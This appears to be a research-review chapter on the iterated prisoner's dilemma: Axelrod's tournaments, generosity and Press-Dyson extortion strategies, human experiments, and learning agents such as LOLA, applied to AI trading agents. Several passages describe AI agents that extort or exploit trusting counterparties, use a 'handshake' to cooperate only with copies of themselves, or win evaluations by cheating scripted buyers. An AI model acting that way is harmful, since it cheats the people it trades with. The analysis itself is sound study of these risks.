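Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, tested a much wider range of strategies by inviting game theorists to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same four payoffs. Fourteen programs and a random player played each other in games of 200 moves. Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won with an average of 504 points a game, compared with 600 for constant mutual cooperation. The eight programs that never defected first, except perhaps near the end of a game, took the top eight places, each averaging at least 472 points.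 The best of the others averaged 401.

One entry, DOWNING, estimated how likely its opponent was to cooperate after DOWNING cooperated and after it defected, then chose whatever seemed best in the long run. It started with both estimates at 50%, which implied that it had nothing to gain by cooperating, so it defected on its first two moves. Many opponents punished it, and it came tenth. Axelrod found that it would have won by a large margin if it had started by assuming that its opponents were responsive. The two versions differ only in their starting belief, so the comparison isolates the effect of a prior, though for just one program in one field of opponents.

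The optimistic version of DOWNING did badly when the field changed. Axelrod sent a report of the first tournament to the entrants in a second, which attracted 62 programs. Two people submitted a revised DOWNING, and both entries finished in the bottom half. Tit for tat won again, but tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row and would have won the first tournament, came 24th. Some entrants had concluded from the report that it pays to be forgiving, and others that it pays to exploit the forgiving. A program called TESTER defected on its first move to test its opponent's response. If the opponent retaliated, TESTER apologized by cooperating; otherwise it defected every other move. It came 46th, but it lowered the scores of programs that were too trusting.

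Axelrod then simulated later tournaments in which each program's share grew in proportion to its score. HARRINGTON, the only program in the top fifteen that would defect first, increased its share for about 200 generations. The programs it exploited then became scarce, and by generation 1,000 it had died out as well.

Tit for tat's success depended partly on who entered the tournament. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reran the surviving original programs 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the runs, and a more elaborate relative of it won 31%. The field was unusually favorable to tit for tat, with an average cooperation rate of 75%, partly because many entrants had designed their programs to get along with it. When they gave every move a 1% chance of being flipped, cooperation fell to 65% and several programs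 overtook tit for tat. In a field of 272 strategies without such errors, programs trained by computer took most of the top places, apparently in part by exploiting weaker ones, and the best original entry came 16th.

In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) similarly found that no single strategy did well in all of the thousands of tournaments among 195 strategies. Researchers have since run such tournaments with language models.

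### Mistakes and generosity

Tit for tat does poorly when players make mistakes. An accidental defection between two tit-for-tat players starts the same alternating defections that JOSS did, and these continue until another accident leads to either mutual cooperation or mutual defection. In a long game, the players spend equal time in each of the four outcomes, so each averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 per trade instead of 3.

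Discover's *Forgiveness Math* recounts how Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund looked for the strategy that evolution would favor in such conditions. In work published in 1992, they let 100 strategies compete, each with its own random chance of cooperating after the other side cooperated and after it defected. Cooperation won in their first runs, but only because a faulty random number generator had produced too many strategies like tit for tat. After they fixed it, always defect took over every time. Making tit for tat as little as 1% of the starting population reversed this. Always defect dominated for about 100 generations, until it had no strategies left to exploit, and then tit for tat recovered. By about generation 300, tit for tat had been replaced by generous tit for tat, which always rewards cooperation and forgives about one defection in three.

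The figure of one third follows from the payoffs. Suppose a player forgives a defection with probability *q*. An opponent that cheats once gains 2 immediately. If it cooperates in the next trade and the player punishes it, it loses 3. Cheating brings no net gain on average as long as 3(1 − *q*) is at least 2, so *q* can be at most 1/3. If there is only a 90% chance of a next trade, the limit falls to about 26%, so an agent in shorter relationships must forgive less often to deter cheating.

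*Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (2015) proves that the results hold in a simplified version with three strategies, and that the possible outcomes depend on how generous the generous players are. If unconditional cooperators can also enter, the population may cycle between strategies. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* describes this cycle in a population of 100 players who sometimes make mistakes. A single tit-for-tat player has a 1.3% chance of taking over a population of defectors, slightly above the 1% expected by chance. Unconditional cooperators then displace tit for tat because they don't retaliate after mistakes, and defectors displace them in turn.

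Another successful strategy, called Pavlov, cooperates with its own kind but exploits partners who never retaliate. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993) reports simulations in which Pavlov did better than tit for tat. Pavlov cooperates if both sides made the same move last time and defects if they made different moves. If it defects by accident against an unconditional cooperator, the moves differ, so it keeps defecting until another mistake occurs.

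### Extortion

An agent can also make cooperation its partner's best reply while keeping most of the gains for itself. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered a family of strategies that do this and called them extortionate.

Suppose the dealer's agent decides what to do from the last trade alone. Let *p*₁ be its probability of disclosing after both sides disclosed, *p*₂ after only the dealer disclosed, *p*₃ after only the buyer disclosed and *p*₄ after both hid. Let *v*₁ to *v*₄ be the long-run shares of these four outcomes. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, give a short proof that starts from a simple fact. In a very long game, the dealer must switch from disclosing to hiding as often as it switches back, so:

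(*p*₁ − 1)*v*₁ + (*p*₂ − 1)*v*₂ + *p*₃*v*₃ + *p*₄*v*₄ = 0

Relative to the payoff of 1 for mutual hiding, the dealer gains 2, −1, 4 and 0 in the four outcomes, and the buyer gains 2, 4, −1 and 0. If the dealer wants three times the buyer's gain, it subtracts three times the buyer's gain from its own in each outcome, which gives −4, −13, 7 and 0. It divides these numbers by 26, so that all the probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and uses the results as the four coefficients in the equation. This gives disclosure probabilities of 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0. By the equation, the dealer's average gain is then three times the buyer's, whatever the buyer does.

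The buyer can raise its own earnings only by raising the dealer's three times as much. If the buyer always discloses, the dealer hides a fault in four trades out of eleven. The buyer then earns about 1.91 per trade, and the dealer earns about 3.73, more than the 3 it would earn if both were always honest. If the buyer always hides, both earn 1.

Whether extortion works depends on how the counterparty reasons. Press and Dyson distinguish a player that only adjusts its behavior to raise its own score from one that realizes its opponent might change too. The first kind gives in to extortion, while the second may refuse to cooperate in the hope of a better offer, even though refusing lowers both players' scores. An agent that extorts therefore relies on most of its counterparties being of the first kind.

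Extortion becomes less profitable as it spreads within a single population, because extortioners meet one another more often and earn only 1 each when they do. With the strategy above, extortioners and unconditional cooperators can coexist if 4/9 of the population are extortioners, and both then average about 2.52 per trade. But a party that always defects would average 3.22 in that mixture, so unconditional defection would soon spread.

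Hilbe and colleagues simulated finite populations in which any strategy with a memory of one move could arise. Selection favored extortion only in populations of about ten players or fewer, where beating a rival matters more than earning a lot. In larger populations, extortion helped cooperation get started and then disappeared. Extortioners do as well as defectors in a population of defectors, so they can spread there by chance, and more cooperative strategies can then displace them.

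Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that the strategies that win in the long run are generous, nearly the opposite of extortion. A generous strategy ties the two payoffs together so that when cooperation breaks down, the generous player loses more than its partner. Its leniency has a limit. In a population of 100, selection cannot favor a replacement as long as the partner loses at least about 51% as much as the generous player. Simulated populations that started with extortion moved to generosity, and populations free to use any strategy based on the previous round spent over 100 times longer near these generous strategies than expected by chance. The proof assumes weak selection, meaning that payoffs have only a small effect on which strategies spread.

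Extortion does better when the two sides come from separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, an example Hilbe and colleagues give. Sellers who extort then never meet other extortioners. They still have to resist the temptation to always cheat once buyers have learned to cooperate, and the side that adapts more slowly is better at this. In one simulation, the slower side ended up with more than 90% of the gains. A dealer's agent that stays the same for a year could be in this position if buyers' agents adjust every week. Human buyers may not give in so easily. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) found that extortion earned less than generosity because human players refused to cooperate fully.

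### An agent that changes its own market

A prior can be accurate when a developer releases an agent and become wrong because the agent succeeds. In the earlier market, where 60% of buyers are exploitable and 40% are retaliatory, always hiding earns 35.6, compared with 30 for tit for tat. If many firms adopt the hiding agent for both buying and selling, it starts to meet copies of itself and earns 10 from each. Once copies make up more than about 22% of its counterparties, its average falls below 30, even if the rest of the market hasn't changed. A tit-for-tat agent would have kept earning 30 however many copies of itself it met.

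Once the agent has spread, the firms using it cannot easily escape the problem. A single firm that switched to tit for tat would earn only about 25, because it would lose its first trade with every hiding agent and give up its profits from exploitable buyers. The developer could have avoided this by considering how the agent's spread would change the market. In reality, the exploitable buyers would also learn or leave, reducing everyone's earnings further.

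Fair agents change the market too. In a population dominated by tit for tat, trusting parties do as well as anyone and have no reason to become careful. As fair agents become more successful, a later entrant may profit more from assuming that its counterparties are exploitable.

Widely copied agents might also learn to treat one another differently from outsiders. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) studied 164 strategies and trained some new ones to succeed in evolving populations. The strategies best at resisting invasion used a "handshake", a pattern of opening moves, to recognize their own kind. A trading agent that did this could look very cooperative in a market full of its copies and still treat everyone else badly.

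### How far the models apply to AI agents

In these models, strategies spread according to what they earn in trade. Developers also select agents by sales and evaluation scores, and customers may choose one for its price or because it fits their existing software. A firm can see its own agent's profits but rarely its competitors', so a better strategy may spread slowly or not at all.

Evaluations may remove the process that punishes exploitation. Suppose a developer tests candidate agents against scripted buyers, 60% of whom never retaliate. An agent that always hides faults will keep winning this test, because its victims don't learn or run out of money. HARRINGTON would never have died out under these conditions. An evaluation that changed its buyers in response to earlier results would be closer to the evolutionary models.

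A large developer can also change the population much faster than natural selection could. The models usually start a new strategy with a few individuals, so tit for tat has difficulty reaching 1/17 of a population of defectors. One update to a popular model could push it past that threshold in a day. An update that made the agent more trusting or more exploitative could undo cooperation just as quickly.

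The biggest difference may be that naive newcomers keep arriving in real markets. Suppose everyone plays tit for tat, and in each generation unconditional cooperators replace 1% of the population. After 59 generations they will exceed 44% of the population, which is enough for cheating to be profitable again. Newcomers also make it harder to drive out existing cheats. If a share *c* of the population consists of unconditional cooperators, tit for tat earns more than always defect only when its own share exceeds (1 + 19*c*)/17. This threshold is 5.9% with no unconditional cooperators, 11.5% when they make up 5% of the population, and 28% when they make up 20%.

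A more varied inflow can have the opposite effect. Baek, Yi and Jeong (2017), in *Duality between cooperation and defection in the presence of tit-for-tat*, studied the same three strategies and found that random switching among them favors cooperation over defection, provided that a cooperator gives up little compared with what the other side gains. Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, found that how quickly new strategies appear and players are replaced can decide whether a population ends in cooperation or defection. A developer would therefore need to know the current mix of its agent's counterparties, how quickly they turn over, and how many of the new ones can defend themselves.

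## Laboratory experiments with human players

Unlike the strategies in evolutionary models, people have beliefs about the other players, and an experimenter can change those beliefs without changing the rules or payoffs. But most economists refuse to lie to participants, so when they announce a different population, they usually have to supply it too.

### A known chance of meeting tit for tat

In 1993 Andreoni and Miller tested the model of Kreps and colleagues, in which a small chance of facing a tit-for-tat player sustains cooperation in a game of known length. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe the design. Each player made 200 choices in one of four treatments:

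| Treatment | Games played | Chance that the counterparty is a tit-for-tat computer |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 200 games of one round | None |
| Partners | 20 games of ten rounds | None |
| Computer0 | 20 games of ten rounds | 0.1% |
| Computer50 | 20 games of ten rounds | 50% |

The groups were small, with 14 players in the one session that Embrey and colleagues reanalyze. The payoffs also made cooperation harder than in the van example. With the benefit of mutual cooperation over mutual defection set to 1, players gained an extra 1.67 by cheating a cooperator and lost 1.33 when cheated, compared with 1 and 0.5 for the vans.

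Players cooperated most in Computer50 and least in Strangers. Partners and Computer0 fell in between, with no significant difference between them. In every treatment with ten-round games, more than 60% of first-round choices were cooperative by the end of the session. Cooperation stayed above 50% for at least six rounds, then fell below 10% in the last round. Among Strangers, cooperation was below 30% in the final ten rounds.

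This is roughly what the model predicts for selfish players, who maintain a reputation only while it benefits them. In Partners and Computer50, players learned to cooperate for longer. The first defection came before round 2 on average in the first game and after round 5 in the last. Partners and Computer0 gave similar results, which suggests that players already expected some people to reciprocate, and that the announced 0.1% chance made little difference.

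The high cooperation in Computer50 is harder to interpret. Half the counterparties really were computers that never defected first, so players were responding to good treatment as well as to the announcement. In the first round of a game, counterparties' behavior can affect a player's choice only through experience of earlier games. Players cooperated more in that round in Partners than in Computer50.

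### Reputation or altruism

Some strangers cooperated even though they had no reputation to protect. Andreoni and Miller found that this cooperation did not decline after 200 single-round games, and concluded that a significant number of players were altruists. *Altruism in Experiments* (Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund, 2007) estimates that about 20% of players would need to be true altruists to explain the results. Andreoni and Miller also said that players' beliefs about how many altruists they would meet may have been accurate.

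Later experiments support the same conclusion. Embrey and colleagues describe one by Mao and others in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. About 40% of them never defected first, although this cost them a significant amount of money. In 2015 Cox, Jones and colleagues showed the player who moved first how the other had behaved in an earlier experiment. This was meant to remove the uncertainty that reputation depends on, so cooperation should have fallen, but it rose.

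Two simpler games separate concern for others from fear of their response. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Proposers tend to offer fair splits. In the dictator game, the recipient cannot refuse, much like an exploitable counterparty. The most common choice is to keep everything, as Andreoni and colleagues report, though people still give away about 25% on average. That falls to about 10% when even the researchers can't be sure who gave what. People are therefore still somewhat fair when the other side is powerless, but much less so than when it can refuse.

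### Lending to a borrower who may default

The lending game that Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, studied is closer to trade. Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, gives the details. One borrower meets eight lenders in turn, and each lender knows what happened in the earlier rounds. A borrower who gets a loan either repays it or defaults. Ordinary borrowers earn most by defaulting, but the experimenters gave some borrowers payoffs that made repayment the better choice, and told everyone how common these honest borrowers were. Their share was 10% in three sessions and 33% in another three. In the 33% sessions, the payoffs in experimental currency were:

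| | Lender | Ordinary borrower |
|---|---|---|
| **No loan** | 10 | 10 |
| **Loan repaid** | 40 | 60 |
| **Default** | −100 | 150 |

An ordinary borrower will default in the last round. If *p* is the chance that the borrower is honest, the last lender should lend only when 40*p* − 100(1 − *p*) > 10, which requires *p* to be above 11/14, or about 79%. Earlier lenders can accept a lower *p* because an ordinary borrower can profit by repaying and appearing honest. The threshold is multiplied by 11/14 for each additional round remaining, so it is 38% in round 5, 30% in round 4 and 15% in round 1. When the announced share of honest borrowers is 33%, lenders should always lend in the first four rounds, and ordinary borrowers should begin to default occasionally in round 4.

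Defaults became more common as the game went on, but borrowers kept repaying longer and repaid more often than the theory predicts. Camerer and Weigelt could explain this by assuming that lenders privately expected 17% of ordinary borrowers to behave honestly too, which they called a homemade prior. This raises the expected share of honest borrowers from the announced 33% to 44% and moves the first predicted defaults from round 4 to round 5. In other sessions, the experimenters assigned no honest borrowers, and a homemade prior of about 17% again gave the best fit.

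If that is right, the players' assumptions about their counterparties combined what the experimenters told them with what they already believed. A description of counterparties in a trading agent's prompt might likewise add to the model's assumptions without replacing them.

The 17% estimate is less reliable than it seems because, as Schmidt points out, Camerer and Weigelt based it only on the first round with substantial defaults. Schmidt fitted several models to all the rounds and found that the corrections they needed were not consistent across designs. Neral and Ochs ran a similar experiment and then reduced the borrower's gain from defaulting. In theory, lenders should then lend less, but borrowers should default as often as before, because they default just often enough to keep lenders undecided, and that rate depends on the lenders' payoffs. Neither prediction held, and a homemade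 prior cannot explain why. The experiments support the idea that borrowers repay to protect a reputation, but they give little reason to trust the model's exact numbers.

### How people respond to extortion

Hilbe and colleagues tested extortion on people by having 60 students each play 60 rounds against one of four programs, two extortionate and two generous. They did not tell the students whether the counterparty was a person or a computer, so the experiment varied the actual counterparty but did not control what the students believed about it.

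| Program | Students who faced it | Program's average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | 16 | €0.192 |
| Mildly extortionate | 14 | €0.208 |
| Mildly generous | 14 | €0.235 |
| Strongly generous | 16 | €0.237 |

Both extortionate programs earned more than their human partners but less than the generous programs, even though the generous programs earned less than their own partners. Students who faced strong extortion made about 13 cents a round, and those who faced strong generosity made about 28.

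The students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extortionate programs, compared with 67.7% against generous ones. Against generous programs, cooperation rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. Against extortionate programs, it barely changed, and a third of the students never cooperated in the last ten rounds.

A student who cooperated 10% less often against a strongly extortionate program lost 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents. More than half of the participants said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions. The students may instead have needed longer to work out that cooperation paid, but the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar incentives.

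Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, tested both explanations. They had 256 students play against the strongly extortionate and strongly generous programs, and varied the length of the game (60 or 500 rounds) and whether the students knew they faced a computer. When students did not know, generosity earned more at either length. When they knew but played only 60 rounds, the two programs earned about the same. Extortion earned more only when students knew and had 500 rounds to learn. On the van example's scale, where mutual cooperation is worth 3, it then earned 2.94 a round and generosity earned 2.26. In the last 60 rounds extortion averaged 3.13, more than a fair partner could have made.

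Because the programs stayed the same, this is clear evidence that people's beliefs about a counterparty change how they treat it. Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine. If so, a firm whose agent openly identifies itself as AI might secure harder terms than a human seller could. However, the computer in the experiment was not earning money for anyone, and customers might be less forgiving of an agent whose profits go to a car dealer.

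In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that people tried to extort a larger share than their partners but succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts destroyed cooperation. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports that human extortioners earned less than generous players until a €10 bonus for competitive success made up the difference. A developer that ranks its agents by how far they outscore their counterparties would be rewarding competitive success in a similar way.

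### When the other player is an AI

People seem to expect language models to be both clever and cooperative. *Human Trust of AI Agents* (Schneier, 2026) describes a paid laboratory experiment using the kind of guessing game that Kim gave to language models, in which perfect reasoners choose zero. Each participant played against both humans and language models, and participants chose significantly lower numbers against the models. Most of the change came from strong strategic reasoners who switched to zero. They cited the models' reasoning ability and, unexpectedly, the models' willingness to cooperate as reasons for the switch.

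People who expect cooperation don't always return it. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, cite research by Karpus and others on single games without communication, in which people expected an AI to be as cooperative as a human but cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. Since their expectations were the same, the difference must lie in how much they cared about the other side.

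Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When Trust Collides*, told 30 participants that they would play 50 rounds against a human, 50 against a rule-based AI and 50 against a language model, but the opponent was always GPT-4 Turbo. What participants were told about their opponent affected how often they cooperated and how readily they restored trust. However, the model could adapt to each participant's moves, so a small initial difference caused by the description might have grown during play.

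In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, 234 participants played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. Each player earned 30 if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator earned nothing. In three of the four treatments, participants played against GPT-5.2 and knew it was an AI. Without chat, they cooperated in 49% of rounds. A single exchange of messages before each game raised this to 84%, and exchanging messages before every round raised it to 85%.

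In the fourth treatment, participants played one another and could chat before every round. They cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those who faced the AI, but the difference was marginally significant and had faded by the last three games. No human pairs played without chat, so the experiment cannot show whether people treat an AI worse than another person when they cannot chat.

The kind of partner also changed how people cooperated. When they could chat before every round, the most common strategy against a human was tit for tat (40%). Against the AI, it was unconditional cooperation (40%, compared with 15% against a human). Taken at face value, this means many people become exploitable when they deal with a friendly AI. With these payoffs, an agent that always defected would still earn less than a fair one unless more than 56% of people were exploitable. But an agent that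 defected once to test each person would earn more than a fair one if more than about 37% were exploitable, provided everyone else forgave as quickly as tit for tat does.

These estimates are uncertain because GPT-5.2 almost always opened by cooperating and rarely defected first, which gave participants few defections to retaliate against. There is some evidence of leniency, since participants who threatened to punish a defection carried out the threat only about half the time.

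### Students, small stakes and fairness

The sums in these experiments were small. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyzes the data of Hilbe and colleagues, reports payoffs of €0 to €0.50 a round, plus €10 for taking part. The players were first-year biology students. Punishing an unfair partner costs little at these stakes, and a business might be more reluctant to do it if that meant giving up a profitable contract.

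A trading agent also acts for someone else, while most players in these experiments decided alone and for themselves. Embrey and colleagues describe an experiment by Kagel and McGee in which pairs of people chose each move together. The pairs defected earlier than individuals did, though cooperation never disappeared.

Concern for fairness is probably the biggest obstacle to applying these results to AI agents. It explains much of why people cooperate with strangers and resist extortion. An agent that only maximizes its principal's profit would do neither, and would give in to an extortioner as soon as it learned that doing so was profitable. The experiments are therefore a better guide to how human customers will treat an AI agent than to how the agent will treat them.

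Even among people, fairness may matter less in a real market than in the laboratory. Andreoni and colleagues describe the economist John List's experiments with sports-card traders, which moved step by step from an abstract laboratory game to real sales on the trading floor. Some sellers still rewarded a generous price with a better card, but concern for their reputation affected the quality they supplied far more.

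## Training experiments: learning agents and their practice partners

Unlike people, who often deal fairly because they care about fairness, the agents in this section only try to earn as much as they can. How they treat a counterparty therefore depends on what they expect from it. Those expectations can come from a hand-written list of counterparty types or from the partners an agent trains with.

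### Planning against a list of types

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy built an agent that uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about a list of types. To choose its next action, it imagines how each type would respond, both immediately and in later rounds. The value of an action *a* is

E(*a*) = Σ P(type) × Σ P(*b* | type) × [*u*(*a*, *b*) + *F*]

The first sum runs over the types and the second over the counterparty's possible next actions *b*. The payoff from the two actions is *u*(*a*, *b*), and *F* is what the agent can expect to earn afterward if it keeps choosing well. The agent takes the action with the highest value.

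The agent's planning horizon is the limited number of rounds it looks ahead. When each side has two choices per round, ten rounds can unfold in more than a million ways, so long horizons take a lot of computation.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested the agent on 186 visitors to a science exhibition in 2012, using a 20-round prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the van example. The list had five types: an unconditional cooperator, tit for tat, tit for two tats, and an optimistic and a pessimistic player that each judge how well the agent reciprocates. All five types had the same prior probability, so the agent initially assumed a 20% chance that a visitor would cooperate unconditionally.

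Each visitor also played against a program that had no list and learned only from how often the visitor cooperated in different situations. The two programs earned about the same on average. But in more than 28% of games, the agent with the list and the visitor both cooperated in at least half of the last ten rounds, which never happened with the other program. Visitors therefore did better against the agent with the list, although it gave no weight to their payoffs. Four of the five types on its list respond to how they are treated, so it could predict that cheating might lower its own payoff. The experiment used only one prior, so it cannot show how a different one would have affected the results.

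### How much the starting probabilities matter

Albrecht and colleagues did vary the prior in their later study. Its 78 games cover every distinct way in which two players with two choices each can rank the four outcomes without ties. The players want the same outcome in 21 games and different outcomes in the other 57, which include the prisoner's dilemma.

A computer generated the candidate types in three ways. Some types tried to lead the agent to a particular pattern of play, and a few of these punished any departure from it. Others were decision trees or small neural networks bred by simulated evolution. The actual counterparty was either a randomly generated type, for 100 rounds, or a program that kept adjusting to the agent's past actions, for 10,000 rounds.

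| Prior | Types it favors | Usual effect, compared with equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A random half of the list | No consistent effect |
| Utility | Those the agent could earn most from | Higher payoffs for the agent |
| Stackelberg | Those that would earn most themselves if the agent played its best response | Higher payoffs for the counterparty, and a higher total and product of payoffs |
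| Welfare and fairness | Those with the highest total or product of payoffs | Similar to Stackelberg, but less consistent |

Four more priors, which minimized the agent's expected loss from planning against the wrong type, had similar effects. The priors did not affect the counterparty's true type, so the differences came from the agent's beliefs. The random prior also concentrated on fewer types but had no consistent effect, which suggests that the types an agent expects matter more than how strongly it expects them.

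Suppose a trading agent's list of counterparty types contains only an unconditional cooperator and tit for tat. The utility prior weights each type by what the agent could earn from it over five rounds, raised to the tenth power. With prisoner's dilemma payoffs ranked from 1 to 4, the agent could earn 20 from the cooperator and 16 from tit for tat, so the prior makes the cooperator about nine times as likely. The Stackelberg prior uses the counterparty's earnings instead, which are 5 for the cooperator and 13 for tit for tat, so it makes tit for tat about 14,000 times as likely. An agent with the utility prior would probably start by cheating, and one with the Stackelberg prior would start by cooperating.

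Longer planning horizons could reduce the prior's effect because the agent could recognize a bad start and steer the counterparty toward a better outcome. They could also increase the effect, as the van payoffs show. Suppose the dealer's agent thinks that a buyer is either exploitable or a tit-for-tat player, and its plans account for what it will learn during the interaction.

| Trades the agent looks ahead | Chance that the buyer is exploitable above which the agent starts by hiding a fault |
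|---|---|
| 1 | Hides whatever its prior |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 10 | 6% |

Agents with priors of 3% and 10% would make the same opening move if they looked three trades ahead. If they looked ten trades ahead, only the agent with the 10% prior would cheat.

Two features of the study limit what it shows about fair dealing. First, Albrecht and colleagues excluded from the 10,000-round tests any game in which one action was always better for the counterparty. This rules out the prisoner's dilemma, so the study's only results for that game come from 100-round games against generated types. Second, the true type was always on the agent's list. In Albrecht and colleagues' longer analysis of wrong lists, an agent has to match a counterparty that alternates left and right, but the only type on its list alternates in the opposite order. The agent picks the wrong side every time and keeps expecting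 to succeed. The researchers suggest adding a model to the list that learns from what the counterparty does.

### Learners that shape other learners

Most learning agents have no written list of counterparty types. In reinforcement learning, an agent adjusts its policy by trial and error to earn more reward, so its training partners determine which policies succeed.

The simplest kind, a naive learner, improves its own policy while treating its partner's as fixed, even though the partner is learning too. Unlike a naive buyer, it adapts. Two naive learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma usually learn to defect, because defecting earns each more against whatever the other is currently doing.

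*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduces LOLA, an agent that takes its partner's learning into account. The two agents have policies θ₁ and θ₂ and expected payoffs V₁ and V₂. A naive learner changes θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). LOLA changes θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the change it predicts a naive partner will make next to raise V₂. LOLA can therefore choose a policy under which its partner gets a higher payoff by cooperating.

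In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation was worth −1 a round to each agent and mutual defection −2. These were the average payoffs after training:

| | With a naive learner | With a LOLA agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner earns** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA agent earns** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

The LOLA agent took the larger share when it met a naive learner, but the naive learner still did better than it would have with another naive learner. Two LOLA agents usually learned something like tit for tat, and earned more than either would have with a naive learner. LOLA initially had direct access to its partner's policy, which a firm would rarely give to a trading partner. In a harder game, where taking the other agent's coins hurt that agent, about 80% of the coins LOLA agents collected were their own. This fell to about 60% when they had to estimate each other's policies from past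 moves.

LOLA's learning rule assumes a population of only naive learners, which is wrong when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls such agents "arrogant" because each assumes that it can shape its opponent's learning without having to adapt itself.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* why two agents that each wrongly assume the other is a naive learner can still end up cooperating. An agent that practices against naive learners learns to extort them. If two such agents then train together, neither gives in as a naive learner would, and both move toward fair terms because each pressures the other to cooperate.

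Meulemans and colleagues also varied how many learning steps a LOLA agent assumed its partner would take. With only a few steps, the imagined partner stayed close to the real one, and two such agents cooperated. With many, each agent tried to extort the other and both earned little. Researchers have rarely changed an assumption built into the agents in this way, but both agents received the same change, so each one's actual partner changed too.

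Learning-aware agents learned to cooperate with one another when their training pool also contained naive learners, but ended up defecting when it did not. This seems to reverse the earlier theory, in which a larger share of exploitable counterparties made cheating more attractive. But the naive learners did not benefit equally. Meulemans and colleagues repeated the experiment with neural networks that had to work out from past play whom they were facing, and the networks cooperated with each other while extorting the naive learners. When the networks practiced only against naive learners, they rarely defected at first, which encouraged the naive learners to cooperate, and then took advantage of them toward the end.

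### Cooperation from a mixed training pool

Weis and colleagues showed in 2026 that cooperation can emerge without separate naive learners or a special learning rule. Their training pool was half other learners and half random fixed strategies, with no labels to tell them apart. Mutual cooperation earned each side 1 point a round, and mutual defection earned 0. An agent that defected against a cooperator earned 2, and the cooperator lost 1.

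Each fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Weis and colleagues drew all five at random between 0 and 1. The learning agents were small neural networks that could use the whole history of the game. Some learned by a standard trial-and-error method called A2C. Others learned to predict how games would unfold, then used those predictions to simulate the next 15 rounds before each move. Both kinds learned to cooperate with other learners.

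Weis and colleagues traced this result through four steps:

1. They trained an agent against fixed strategies alone. It learned to identify a strategy from its moves and switch to the best response within the same game, while its network stayed the same.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, because the frozen agent moved toward whatever paid best and the newcomer could control what that was. With A2C, the extorter earned about 1.25 a round, more than it could have earned from mutual cooperation.
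3. They trained two extorters against each other. Each pushed the other toward cooperation during a game, and further training then reinforced the change. Some pairs using A2C later fell back into mutual defection.
4. They trained agents in the mixed pool, where all these pressures apply at once. An agent has to keep adapting because it meets so many fixed strategies, and this leaves it open to pressure from other learners.

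The second step should concern anyone who deploys a trading agent. An agent that adapts during a negotiation while its network stays the same resembles the frozen agent, so a counterparty that could trade with copies of it thousands of times might train an extorter against it.

Removing the fixed strategies led to mutual defection. Mutual defection also emerged when the pool stayed mixed but agents were told at the start of each game whether they faced a learner and, if not, which fixed strategy they faced.

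The result with identified opponents is more surprising, because better information made everyone worse off. Weis and colleagues argue that an agent that already knows whom it faces doesn't need to infer this from its partner's moves, so it never develops the adaptability that lets another learner push it toward cooperation. This resembles the theory of Kreps and colleagues, in which doubt about the other side's type sustains cooperation. But these agents had accurate labels throughout training, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a developer added labels only after training.

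Removing the fixed strategies also changed the initial training of the agents that simulated future rounds. They started by learning from random moves instead of the original games, so two things changed at once. The fixed strategies supplied either half of each agent's games or none, so the experiment can't show whether 10% would be enough for cooperation or whether cooperation would continue at 90%.

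### What happens to naive partners

Cooperation among learners is weak evidence of how they would treat a partner that can't defend itself. An agent that has learned to play best responses should defect in every round against an unconditional cooperator. It then earns 2 a round instead of 1, while the cooperator loses 1 a round and would have done better by defecting too.

Training against the fixed strategies in the pool would also have taught agents to defect most of the time. Whatever the partner does, cooperating in a round lowers an agent's payoff by 1, and the partner's cooperation in the next round is worth 2. If a partner reacts only to the agent's last move, cooperating raises the agent's total payoff only when it makes the partner more likely to cooperate by over 50 percentage points. When the partner's probabilities of cooperating after cooperation and after defection are both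 random, this is true of only one partner in eight. The strategies in the experiment also reacted to their own last moves, so the share may differ.

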